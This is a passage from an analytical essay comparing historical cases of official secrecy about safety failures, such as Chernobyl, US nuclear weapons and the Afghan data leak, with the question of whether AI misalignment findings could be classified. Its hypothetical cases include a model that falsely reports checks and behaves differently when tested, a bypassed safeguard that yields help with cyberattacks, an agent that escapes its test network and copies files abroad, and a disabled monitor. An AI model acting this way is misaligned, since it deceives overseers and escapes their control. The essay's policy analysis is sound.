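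Other evidence suggests the danger was real. Researchers who had surveyed affected Afghans told the House of Commons Defence Committee in October 2025 that 49 respondents blamed the leak for the killing of a relative or colleague. Respondents may not have known why the killers chose their victims, and people who had lost someone may have been more willing to answer. The survey therefore cannot establish how many people died because of the leak, but it is a reason not to treat Rimmer's conclusion as final.

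The official reviews have examined the ministry's competence more than its motives. In September 2025 the National Audit Office reported that the ministry could not say exactly how much it had spent on the secret route. In November the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, found that the ministry had known the risks of handling such data on unsuitable systems.

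The ministry had reason to hide its error. The error was dangerous, its consequences were costing hundreds of millions of pounds, and a general election was approaching in which immigration was a major issue. The ministry did not inform Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members routinely handle secret material. If officials had been worried only about the Taliban, they would have had little reason to exclude the committee. The Afghans on the list didn't know either, so they could not decide for themselves whether to move house or go into hiding.

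Ben Wallace, the defence secretary who applied to the court, denied any cover-up. He said he had sought an ordinary injunction for about four months, and that the judge had gone further. The ministry had also reported the leak to the data protection regulator. After Labour won the election in July 2024, its ministers kept the order in force for another year. As with the Pentagon Papers, the politicians now defending the secrecy had not made the mistake, since the leak had happened under the Conservatives. But the ministry's permanent staff remained in place, and the new ministers had their own reasons to fear questions about the cost.

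Whether the ministry acted to avoid embarrassment is disputed. The case for secrecy was strongest in the first months, when nobody knew who had the list and few people had been moved to safety. It weakened as the danger began to seem smaller and the likely cost to the government grew. Officials may therefore have begun with a good reason and then stayed silent partly because it was convenient.

### The four cases compared

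Only the AEC's officials left written proof that they wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Mixed motives are more common. The bomber report contained some sensitive information, Taguba's probably did too, and the Afghan list could have got people killed. The engineer's memo in the state AI program most closely resembles the bomber report, because the passages that show someone was negligent also describe how the system fails. If the program's manager classified it, a later investigator would probably also call the case "disputed".

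None of these secrets came out because someone successfully invoked a ban on concealment. A presidential inquiry obtained the AEC's papers, a change in Air Force policy made the crash report public, sources leaked the Taguba report, and a judge lifted the Afghan order after a review the government had commissioned. These are only the cases that became public, so they can't show how often concealment succeeds permanently.

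Each delay in the table runs from the decision to keep the information secret, except for the Taguba report, where it runs from the end of the investigation.

| Case | Stated reason for secrecy | Evidence that officials wanted to avoid blame | Grade | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC radiation experiments | National security, in public; lawsuits and public opinion, in private | Strong: officials wrote it down | Shown by documents | Almost 47 years |
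| B-29 crash (*Reynolds*) | Secret mission and equipment; frank accident inquiries | Weak to moderate: proof of negligence, and a security claim made only after another argument had failed | Disputed | About 46 years to release, 50 to discovery by a victim's family |
| Taguba report | None given for the report; danger to troops given for the photographs | Moderate: a Secret marking on a finding of crimes, which senior officials could not explain | Plausible | Less than two months |
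| Afghan data leak | Risk to the lives of people on the list | Moderate: a costly error, kept from a committee trusted with secrets | Disputed | 683 days |

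## What do secret technical programs do with evidence of their own safety failures?

A manager who classifies the engineer's memo about the disabled monitor could still have the monitor repaired, or could hide the failure and leave the monitor disabled. The staff who run the model every day might also not see the memo, and would go on trusting a monitor that doesn't work. Secret technical programs have produced all three outcomes, and some faults have moved from one to another over the years. The known cases overrepresent faults that somebody eventually exposed.

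### Sixteen years on alert

In 1966 and 1968, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland. None of the bombs caused a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in some went off and scattered plutonium. After the second crash, the Pentagon required that a warhead's chance of a premature nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million in an accident, and no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal storage and handling.

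Safety boards had existed since at least 1957, according to a declassified history published by the National Security Archive (2022), but their assurances had been vague. Officials had long quoted odds of one in a million without saying what they applied to. Bill Stevens, who ran the new safety department at Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that if the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in a hundred.

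Sandia designed the electrical parts of the weapons, and its engineers began burning and crushing components to see how they failed. They found that a charred circuit board could start conducting electricity, and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. By 1972 they had a remedy, which was to seal the critical parts behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closed only when it received a coded signal from an operator, and the other only when it sensed the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two failed independently, the chance of both failing was below one in a million. The engineers also added a weak link, a part the weapon needed to explode, which would break in a fire before the switches did.

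Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the classified accident reports. He had not known about many of the accidents, because secrecy had kept the reports from the weapons' designers. He concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time" and wanted to fit the new safety devices to older bombs. At a briefing in February 1974, some Sandia managers objected that this would imply the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the work would use up research money. Most accounts of the argument rely on Peurifoy and his allies, who were not neutral.

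Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, next briefed a general at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. So later in 1974 Fowler put the warning in a letter. He listed weapons that the military should modify or retire and asked that someone tell the Secretary of Defense about the danger of keeping them on alert. If an accident happened, officials who had received the letter could not claim that nobody had warned them.

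The repairs still took years. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes a list of planned upgrades, apparently from 1979, in which work on several bombs was due to start between 1981 and 1983. The list classes the SRAM-A missile's warhead as "not recommended for modernization", pending an Air Force safety review and a study of a possible successor. In 1981 Sandia's president reported that funding problems had delayed the upgrade of one bomb by a year and a disagreement with the Army had held up another.

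SRAM-A was a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood loaded and ready beside the runway. An engine fire or a collision with another aircraft might have scattered plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. Specialists had raised this concern repeatedly since 1974, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by three scientists led by the physicist Sidney Drell. The Air Force took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concern became public.

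The Drell panel attributed the 16-year delay to the military's priorities. The military had put performance first during the Cold War, and within a limited budget it had preferred building new weapons to modifying old ones. The officials who could have ordered repairs had clearances, so classification did not keep the facts from them. It did keep the facts from voters and most legislators, who might have objected to those priorities. Publicity may well have forced the decision in June 1990, but two other developments could also have prompted it. The Cold War was ending, and new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some warheads were more dangerous than anyone had thought.

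The panel published most of its findings in December 1990 and put its discussion of individual weapons in a separate secret section. It reported publicly that only about half the stockpile had the new electrical protection, and only a quarter had explosives that were very hard to set off by accident. It also described a tradeoff in the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads used ordinary explosives close to a rocket motor that could detonate. Safer explosives would have meant weaker warheads, a range perhaps 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Readers could judge that tradeoff without learning how to build a weapon. The British government later ordered a review of its own weapons in light of the panel's findings, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991).

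No American nuclear weapon has ever accidentally caused a nuclear explosion. The physicist Ray Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect" in his report for Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. That record is good evidence against the idea that secrecy leads quickly to disaster, but weaker evidence that the old bombs were safe enough. Even if the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would have been 64 percent.

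By the mid-1990s the military had dealt with most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The managers who had expected replacement or retirement to solve the problem were partly right, but for nearly two decades they had relied on no accident happening first.

### What the reactor's designers did not tell its operators

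The RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, had two dangerous features. When cooling water in the core turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and make still more steam. The emergency shutdown also briefly increased the power in some conditions.

The second problem came from the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons to slow the reaction, and most had a length of graphite hanging below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. The rod took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as it dropped, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up until the absorbing section arrived.

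On 30 November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the reactor's design treated the accident as a result of that design, and in 1976 it called for urgent work on the shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute, which was in charge of the science, wanted an additional, faster system. Nobody built one. The people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real cause of the accident, according to a 1991 Soviet inquiry under N. A. Shteynberg, which appears as an annex to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7. (The IAEA is the United Nations' nuclear agency.)

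The operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut the reactor down if the "operating reactivity margin" fell below 15, meaning roughly that fewer than 15 rods' worth of absorber was left in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the core. The manuals did not mention that with a low margin the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had a motive to blame the designers, but the Soviet inquiry supports him on this point. Operators who thought the limit was only about uneven power had less reason to fear crossing it.

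Engineers measured the control-rod effect directly in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl, where the new reactor was Unit 4, which exploded in 1986. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Engineers proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn.

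The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about this finding and promised changes, whereas the cause of the Leningrad accident had been hidden. But he did not redesign the rods, and his proposed limit never reached the operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the matter was apparently "forgotten".

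On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. They had pulled out almost all the control rods to keep the reactor running. A later calculation put the reactivity margin at the equivalent of 8 inserted rods, but the crew probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserts the rods. Three seconds later, alarms recorded power rising dangerously fast. Research after the accident found that with a margin of 7, inserting the rods would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

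At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed an extremely improbable combination of operator violations. The IAEA's advisers accepted this in their first report, but six years later they withdrew or qualified many of the specific charges:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | What the advisers wrote in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below a minimum power of 700 megawatts | No such limit existed, though there should have been one |
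| They blocked a turbine signal that would have shut the reactor down and saved it | Normal procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The test plan required it and the chief engineer had approved it; it probably did not affect the accident |
| They ran the reactor with too small a reactivity margin | They did, but they did not know why the limit mattered for safety |

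Soviet investigators had identified some of the design defects by early June 1986, and within six weeks of the accident engineers had announced changes to the remaining reactors, including keeping all the main rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. No one had acted on the control-rod fault until it killed people, and the government left it out of its account in Vienna even while fixing it. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for another cause and were apparently the first to suggest the control-rod effect publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

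Chernobyl is the clearest example of a program leaving its operators ignorant of a known danger, but secrecy was only one cause. The IAEA blamed poor communication, weak regulation and a general lack of "safety culture" in its conclusions, which do not mention classification. The designers had poor computers and apparently did not realise that the flaw could lead to a catastrophe. The investigators who criticised them worked for the safety regulator, which had its own reputation to protect. The IAEA's advisers still thought the crew had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot, and were not certain that the control rods had set off the final surge.

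By August 1986, however, the government had reports describing the defects, and engineers were already correcting them, so ignorance is a poor excuse for the account given in Vienna.

### Repairs behind closed doors

A program can also keep a fault secret and fix it quickly. The Drell panel praised the "rapid attention" that American officials gave to a serious safety problem in nuclear artillery shells. Their departments had left the SRAM-A missile on alert for 16 years. The public report did not describe the fault in the shells or explain why officials acted faster on it. Perhaps the repair was cheaper or the danger more obvious.

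Britain's Windscale fire is a better-documented example. Windscale, in north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Neutron bombardment gradually built up energy in their graphite, which operators released from time to time by heating the core. On 10 October 1957, one reactor caught fire after operators had heated it a second time. Daxue Sun quotes a witness who told the inquiry that staff had done this several times before "with no serious ill effects".

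The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, appointed the inquiry with the prime minister's approval. Sir William Penney, the leader of Britain's bomb program, chaired it. The other members were the deputy director of the Authority's research centre and two professors from its panel of engineering consultants (Hansard, 1957). They knew the technology, but none was independent of the Authority. In nine days they interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of their *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (reprinted in a journal in 2017).

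Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had just returned from Washington, where he had repaired relations with the United States after the Suez crisis. Britain wanted American help with nuclear weapons, and evidence of mistakes at its plutonium plant could have hurt its case. On the night he received the report, Macmillan wrote, "How are we to deal with Sir William Penney's report". On 8 November, according to Hansard, he told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give the fullest possible information, and published what he called "a less technical version". The full report did not become public until January 1988.

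Macmillan had a strong political reason to hold the report back, but he may have had others. A technical account of a plutonium reactor could well have contained real secrets, and Penney's own committee prepared the shorter version. Macmillan's decision denied the public a complete account of who had done what, but it did not leave anyone operating a reactor they misunderstood, since the Authority had the full text within days and neither reactor ever ran again.

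The US Navy's nuclear reactors, which have powered submarines and aircraft carriers since the 1950s, are the best evidence that secrecy and safety can coexist. Much of their design is classified, yet the Navy has run them for thousands of reactor-years and reports no reactor accident that harmed people or the environment. It has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, but neither loss is known to have involved a reactor accident.

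The Navy's record is partly its own account, and outsiders cannot check how many near misses it has had. But hiding a large radioactive release would be hard, because the ships visit foreign ports and the Navy publishes regular monitoring reports. How the program is run probably matters more than what it publishes. One headquarters is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the program, insisted that operators understand both the reactor and the rules for running it, and he required ships' captains to report problems directly to him. His successors normally serve for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of ignoring a fault. Soviet operators, by contrast, had a rule whose purpose they didn't know, and the designers, the plants and the regulator could each treat the problem as someone else's.

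The Navy's example doesn't show how secrecy affects safety in general. Its first reactors were novel, but it has spent decades refining fairly similar designs. Its crews also live a few metres from the reactors, so they have an interest in keeping them safe. A state AI program would have new models every few months, and its managers might not be the people most exposed if a model got out of control.

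### When outsiders cannot tell

During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials said the Army's Patriot missiles were destroying most of the Iraqi Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and concluded that the Patriots had mostly missed. He published his argument in *International Security*.

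Raytheon, which made the Patriot, claimed that the article used classified material. The claim was not absurd, because Postol had attended two secret briefings at the company's headquarters. He said he had worked entirely from public videotapes and news stories, and accused the Army and Raytheon of trying to intimidate him into silence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*. Pentagon security investigators became involved, and someone in government treated the published article as Secret. The government had removed that marking by early April, according to Science's *More controversy over Patriot missile critic* (1992).

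Classifying the article so late could do little to keep it from Iraq, but could make Postol afraid to discuss it. *Placebo Defense*, a study of the dispute, describes officials using secrecy as a weapon in an argument about facts. Officials later conceded that they had inflated the Patriot's success rate during the war. Jeremiah Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 1999 and found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the videotapes. They thought most objections to the video evidence were weak. Robert Stein, a Raytheon vice president, disagreed in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), written with Kantelis and Zimmerman.

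None of this proves that anyone classified the article to hide a failure. Someone who knew that Postol had attended secret briefings might honestly have suspected a leak. A later dispute shows that such suspicions can be correct. In May 2000 Postol wrote to the White House about problems with a different missile defence system and enclosed documents from a contractor's former employee. *DOD Security Classification* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the letter did contain classified information and that the Pentagon had followed the rules. The employee had obtained the documents from Pentagon investigators, who had redacted them badly. The GAO's finding does not show that Postol was wrong about the system.

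The Patriot doesn't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes, because the two sides disagreed about whether it had failed. Officials with access to all the Army's records could tell the public that anyone who had seen the secret evidence, critics included, would agree with them. Postol could answer only because thousands of people had watched the missiles on television.

In 2017 the Pentagon stopped the military services from publishing the overall results of nuclear inspections, which check how units handle, maintain and guard nuclear weapons. The services had published these results for decades. Under the revised instruction, issued on 10 March, even a unit that passed could no longer say so in an award citation, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). An Air Force spokesman said the change would avoid revealing "potential vulnerabilities to adversary forces".

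There is a good reason to withhold failures, since a failed security inspection at a named base could tell an enemy or a thief where to go. The same reason applies to passes, because if ten bases are inspected and the Air Force announces nine passes, everyone knows which base failed. The Pentagon withheld both, so it did not release results selectively in a way that would suggest officials were protecting their reputation.

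Other evidence points towards embarrassment as the motive. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons expert at the federation, said that decades of publication had caused no reported harm. In July 2017 CBS News carried an Associated Press report that the change followed a secret recommendation made three years earlier in Pentagon reviews of the nuclear force. Those reviews dealt with real failings, which publishing inspection grades had not caused. A critic quoted in the report said that the policy did not distinguish between protecting valid secrets and "shielding incompetence". The security argument for withholding a grade is also weaker once the unit has fixed the problem, though the fault might reveal something about similar units.

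Inspections continue under the new rule, and commanders presumably still see the results. The units may be correcting their faults as quickly as before, or more slowly because nobody outside is watching. The public and most legislators can no longer tell which from the grades.

### What got faults fixed

People inside the program found the fault in both the American bombs and the Soviet reactor years before anyone corrected it, but they lacked the power to order a repair. Sandia could recommend new switches, but the military decided what to do with its weapons. In the Soviet Union, the organisation that designed the faulty rods was also expected to fix them, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. That ministry, whose official business was "intermediate sized machinery", also built the country's nuclear weapons.

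Outside panels with clearances helped, but slowly. In 1985 a presidential task force under William Clark found it "distressing" that the military had begun modifying weapons only in 1984, although engineers had identified how to do so in 1973. Its work led to a new council on nuclear weapons. In 1988 another panel, under Gordon Moe, warned that "attention to safety has waned", and officials responded with a safety committee and a study of SRAM-A. Yet the missile stayed on alert until the public learned of the danger. The Drell panel reported six months later, too late to have caused the missile's removal from alert, but it published the wider problem in a form that legislators and foreign governments could use.

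Legislators could also force a problem into the open. During the Reagan administration, a House subcommittee announced that safety problems at the country's main nuclear weapons plants endangered workers and nearby residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. Recommendations alone achieved less. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended safer explosives for all future nuclear weapons, but in 1983 the Navy chose ordinary explosives for the new Trident warhead.

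Accidents brought change faster. The crashes in Spain and Greenland led to numerical safety standards, and Chernobyl led within weeks to changes that Soviet engineers had been proposing for years. Earlier accidents in both programs had changed much less. The one at Leningrad produced a new rule without a full explanation, and dozens of American weapon accidents before 1966 had mostly reassured people that the bombs were safe. An accident seems to have forced change mainly when it was too large to hide or explain away.

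Outsiders sometimes used evidence the program did not control to expose a fault. Western analysts could try to reproduce a published power surge, and Postol had television footage. If a model switched off its monitor inside a government data centre, people outside might have no comparable evidence.

The Drell panel thought the program's internal safety reviewers needed more independence. Most members of the existing review groups were military officers or civilians who reported directly to the service that wanted the weapon. A one-star admiral chaired a committee that included two-star officers, which the panel called a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The panel proposed teams to look for flaws in each weapon. These teams would include no one from the group developing the weapon and could go directly to the two cabinet secretaries responsible.

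It also wanted officials in a dispute to have to show that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. In the early 1970s, Peurifoy had similarly argued to Fowler that nobody could go on presuming the old bombs were safe, though he did not say they were unsafe.

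## Could evidence of AI misalignment be lawfully classified?

A state AI program could lawfully classify at least part of almost any report that its model is misaligned or that a safeguard has failed. Often only a small part needs secrecy, but an official could usually give an honest security reason for classifying the whole report. The government has no general power, however, to make a private laboratory's research secret.

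### Who owns the finding

Obama's order applies only to information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control ..." the US government. Such orders generally bind only executive agencies, according to *Classification Under Executive Orders*. If a private laboratory tests its own model with its own money, officials cannot classify the results. They could classify their own analysis of the results, but the laboratory could still publish the results themselves.

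The rules differ for findings that the government hired a contractor to produce. Roosevelt's 1940 order already covered commercial establishments that developed or made arms for the Army and Navy. Under the current order, contractors, licensees and grantees also have the engineer's duty to refer possibly sensitive findings to the responsible agency.

The boundary is less clear when a company sells the same model to the public and to the military. Suppose the company's tests of the commercial version show that the model lies to the people supervising it, and the military version has the same fault. The company can publish its commercial results, while a report it wrote for the military could be classified Secret. But the published results would reveal most of the secret report, so officials would have a strong reason to write a contract that stops the company from publishing the commercial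 results too.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that American forces depend on without prior government approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum gives officials control over the systems, not over what vendors know about them. But a vendor that found a dangerous fault would probably have to explain it to officials to get approval for a repair, and they might then classify the explanation.

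In a fully nationalised program, every test result meets the ownership condition. The government might come close to this without taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government could monopolise the computing power needed to train frontier models, which might amount to a ban on training them anywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Researchers who then joined the government's project would produce their findings for the government. A safety test result that a company could have chosen to publish one year could be classified the next, even if publishing it had become no more dangerous.

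### Permitted subjects

The finding must also fall into one of the eight categories in section 1.4 of the order. Category (e) covers scientific, technological or economic matters, and category (g) covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of things such as systems, installations and projects, but both apply only to matters relating to national security. A fault in an AI homework assistant wouldn't normally qualify. But a government would probably have justified a state AI program on security grounds, so the program's managers could usually show the connection easily.

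Category (e) could cover almost any technical finding about such a program's models. Category (g) is narrower but often fits better, since a failed safeguard is nearly always a vulnerability. Misalignment fits (g) less obviously because it can arise without an enemy. However, *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that a model an enemy has tampered with may behave much like a misaligned one. Many of the same tools detect both, so a report on misbehaviour those tools had missed would interest a saboteur.

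Section 1.7(b) forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". A general discovery, such as that a common training method teaches models to fake success, has a good claim to this protection. The claim is weak for a test of one government model, because the test concerns a particular system with a security purpose. The engineer's memo about the disabled monitor might contain both kinds of information, in which case the engineer could use section 1.7(b) to argue for publishing the general lesson but not the test result.

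A 1985 White House directive, NSDD-189 (*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*), also protects university researchers. The Reagan administration issued it after a National Academy of Sciences study found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed only slightly to the loss of American technology to the Soviet Union. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires an agency to control the research, it must do so by classifying it, and it must consider whether to classify before it awards the grant or contract.

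The directive would help a university team with a federal grant to study deception in publicly available models, but it would do much less for a state program's own staff. "Fundamental research" means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it excludes proprietary research, industrial development and design. The definition therefore depends partly on custom. If a state program stopped publishing its safety research, officials could say that its results were not ordinarily published and so were not fundamental research.

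The directive also leaves room for restrictions under other statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Pentagon later reaffirmed the policy for research it funds under contract, according to the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

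In March the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the directive "still-current", but warned that the government might narrow the related exemption from export controls where projects or collaborators posed higher security risks. Recent measures have mostly concerned who takes part in research rather than what they publish. In January 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) barred fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies and ordered more vetting. A White House strategy in August called for "novel security solutions" to protect research, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

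### Three reports from one program

Suppose the engineer's program produces three more reports, one on a deceptive model, one on a safeguard that testers can bypass, and one on an agent that left its permitted environment. All three concern government-owned models.

**The deceptive model.** Testers ask a model to check 200 pieces of software. In 14 cases it claims to have run a check that it skipped, and it does this less often when it sees signs that it is being tested. Categories (e) and (g) both cover this finding. Someone who had tampered with a model could use a list of those signs to help it pass inspection. Publishing the exact test could also make it unreliable, because developers might train later models on the text. These dangers would mostly end when the program replaced the test.

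The bare finding is much harder to justify keeping secret, because companies already publish similar ones. CNAS reports that OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5 model sometimes claimed to have performed actions it had not. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80 percent of the time on some misalignment tests, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. An official might reply that armies don't depend on a company's chatbot in the same way, and that an enemy who knew commanders couldn't trust their model might take advantage in a crisis. That is a real reason for secrecy while forces rely on the model, but a poor one after they stop using it, and the same argument could excuse hiding almost any defect in military equipment.

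**The bypassed safeguard.** Testers find a way to word requests so that the model helps with cyberattacks when it should refuse. Category (g) clearly covers this, and the case for secrecy is the strongest of the three because anyone with access to the model could use the method as soon as they read it. Even announcing that a bypass exists might prompt people to look for it, so a short delay before any announcement could be sensible.

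The danger from the program's own model would largely end once staff had repaired every copy and confirmed that the repair worked. It could last longer if other models shared the weakness, or if a foreign service had stolen a copy, since the thief would not install the repair. Obama's order lets an official tie the end of secrecy to an event rather than a date, such as confirmation that the repair works. If the official cannot identify an earlier date or event, the normal period is 10 years, with up to 25 for information that stays sensitive longer. A program that replaced its models every few months would therefore find it hard to justify a guide that kept all monitor tests secret for 25 years.

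**The agent outside its environment.** Staff tell an agent to look for flaws on a sealed test network. It finds a gap that lets it reach the internet and copies files to a foreign university's server. The gap is a vulnerability under category (g). If the agent was preparing for a military or intelligence operation, category (a) or (c) could also cover the work, and category (d), foreign relations, might apply because the server is foreign. Disclosure could show others how to use the gap or reveal the operation. The risk from the gap ends when staff close it, but the risk to the operation may last for years.

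Secrecy could be dangerous here, because if the files included a working copy of the model, the university would need to know in order to find it. CNAS warns that once a model has copied itself elsewhere and can run independently, its operators lose most of their usual means of changing it or shutting it down. But under the order's four conditions, the only harm that counts is damage from disclosure, so an official could lawfully classify the incident even if secrecy were likely to do more harm. Senior officials could still choose to release the information in an exceptional case.

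A careful official could divide the three reports roughly like this:

| Report | Publish promptly | Publish later | Keep secret for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive model | How often it gave false reports and how serious they were, unless forces currently depend on it | The test and the signs the model recognised, once staff have replaced the test | Details of any secret military tasks |
| Bypassed safeguard | That testers beat a safeguard, and what harm it was meant to prevent, after any short delay for emergency measures | The general weakness and the repair, once staff have confirmed the repair on every copy | Instructions that would still work on other models |
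| Agent outside its environment | What happened, whether staff have stopped the agent, and what affected people should check | How it got out, once staff have closed the gap | The secret operation |

The order's rule on classified addenda supports this kind of division. But dividing a report takes time, and an official may worry about revealing too much by accident. That official could also cite Section 1.7(e), which lets an agency classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new that meets the standard for secrecy. Forty harmless summaries of failed tests, for instance, might together show which kind of attack the program cannot detect.

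Officials also know that they can rarely reverse a release. Once an agency has declassified and released information, it can classify it again only if the agency head personally approves in writing and the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Recovering a report posted on the web would be nearly impossible. The rule protects readers, but it also gives cautious officials a reason to delay releasing information.

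In all three cases, an official could honestly say that releasing the full report would pose a security risk. Bureaucratic secrecy could therefore keep the entire report from the public even if no one wanted to hide a failure, in which case the ban on classifying information to conceal mistakes would not apply.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act reaches further than Obama's order because it covers private research. It treats certain information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning classified as soon as anyone produces it, even without access to government secrets. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that an AI model could break this law by giving instructions for building a nuclear bomb, even if it had worked them out from public sources. They suggest that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, might themselves be born secret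 if people could retrieve such information from them.

Courts have not settled how the Act applies to AI. If the theory is right, a company that tested a safeguard and got a usable bomb design could not lawfully publish the transcript. But the transcript would be secret because of the design, so the company could still have a good case for reporting that the safeguard had failed. A test in which a model lied about checking software would normally fall outside the Act.

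Several writers cite the Act as a precedent for controlling AI research, mainly to keep dangerous methods from spreading, not to conceal failures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists born-secret information, patent secrecy and censorship before publication among the precedents worth studying. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest legal analysis. It concludes that no agency now has authority to classify private AI research, and that courts would expect Congress to grant such a major power explicitly. The Defense Production Act, which some might try to use instead, is meant to increase supplies of essential goods. Mark and Scher consider classification a sound policy for dangerous AI, which gives extra weight to their conclusion that current law does not provide for it.

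Even a new statute would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government would probably have to ask a court for an order to stop a private researcher from publishing. Judges presume that such orders are unconstitutional unless publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the born-secret rule.

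A working method for getting weapons help from a model might meet this test. A report that a model had deceived its testers probably would not, unless the government could show that publication itself would cause the damage. Mark and Scher thought in September 2025 that a court would want hard evidence of danger, and that AI had not yet shown its destructive power as the bomb had. The government might therefore have to produce evidence of misalignment to justify keeping AI research secret, though it could ask to show the most sensitive parts to a judge in private. The engineer signed a nondisclosure agreement to get access to the program, and so has a much weaker free-speech claim than a private researcher.

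A new law's definitions would determine how much safety evidence it covers. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, which is meant to halt dangerous AI development, would restrict improvements to the methods used to create frontier models and forbid people to publish research that an international body had banned. A report that only described deception would seem to fall outside that definition, but one that explained which new training method had caused it might fall within it.

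In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes that developers submit research in controlled areas to inspectors before publication, as one way to verify a treaty restricting AI research. An inspector could clear a safety finding within minutes if software did most of the checking. But the developer would need permission to publish, so slow or cautious inspectors could keep a finding from the public without deciding that it was dangerous. Scher acknowledges that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use such controls to suppress legitimate research.

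### Patents, contracts and private requests

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. It lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that have national security implications, and the government has issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography patents over the decades. The Act offers little scope for hiding a failed test, which is not an invention, but the government could use it to hide a remedy. If a company tried to patent a better way to monitor deceptive models, a secrecy order might keep other developers from learning about the method, and about the fault it was meant to correct if the application described that fault.

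Contracts are a more practical way to keep such evidence secret. A development contract could require a company to get approval before publishing any test of a model it supplies, whether or not the results met the standard for classification. Officials would not have to identify any damage to national security, and the restriction could last as long as the parties agreed. The company might be glad to accept it, because news of a failed safeguard could drive away customers. NSDD-189 would limit such terms for fundamental research at universities, but much of a commercial developer's work is proprietary and so falls outside the directive.

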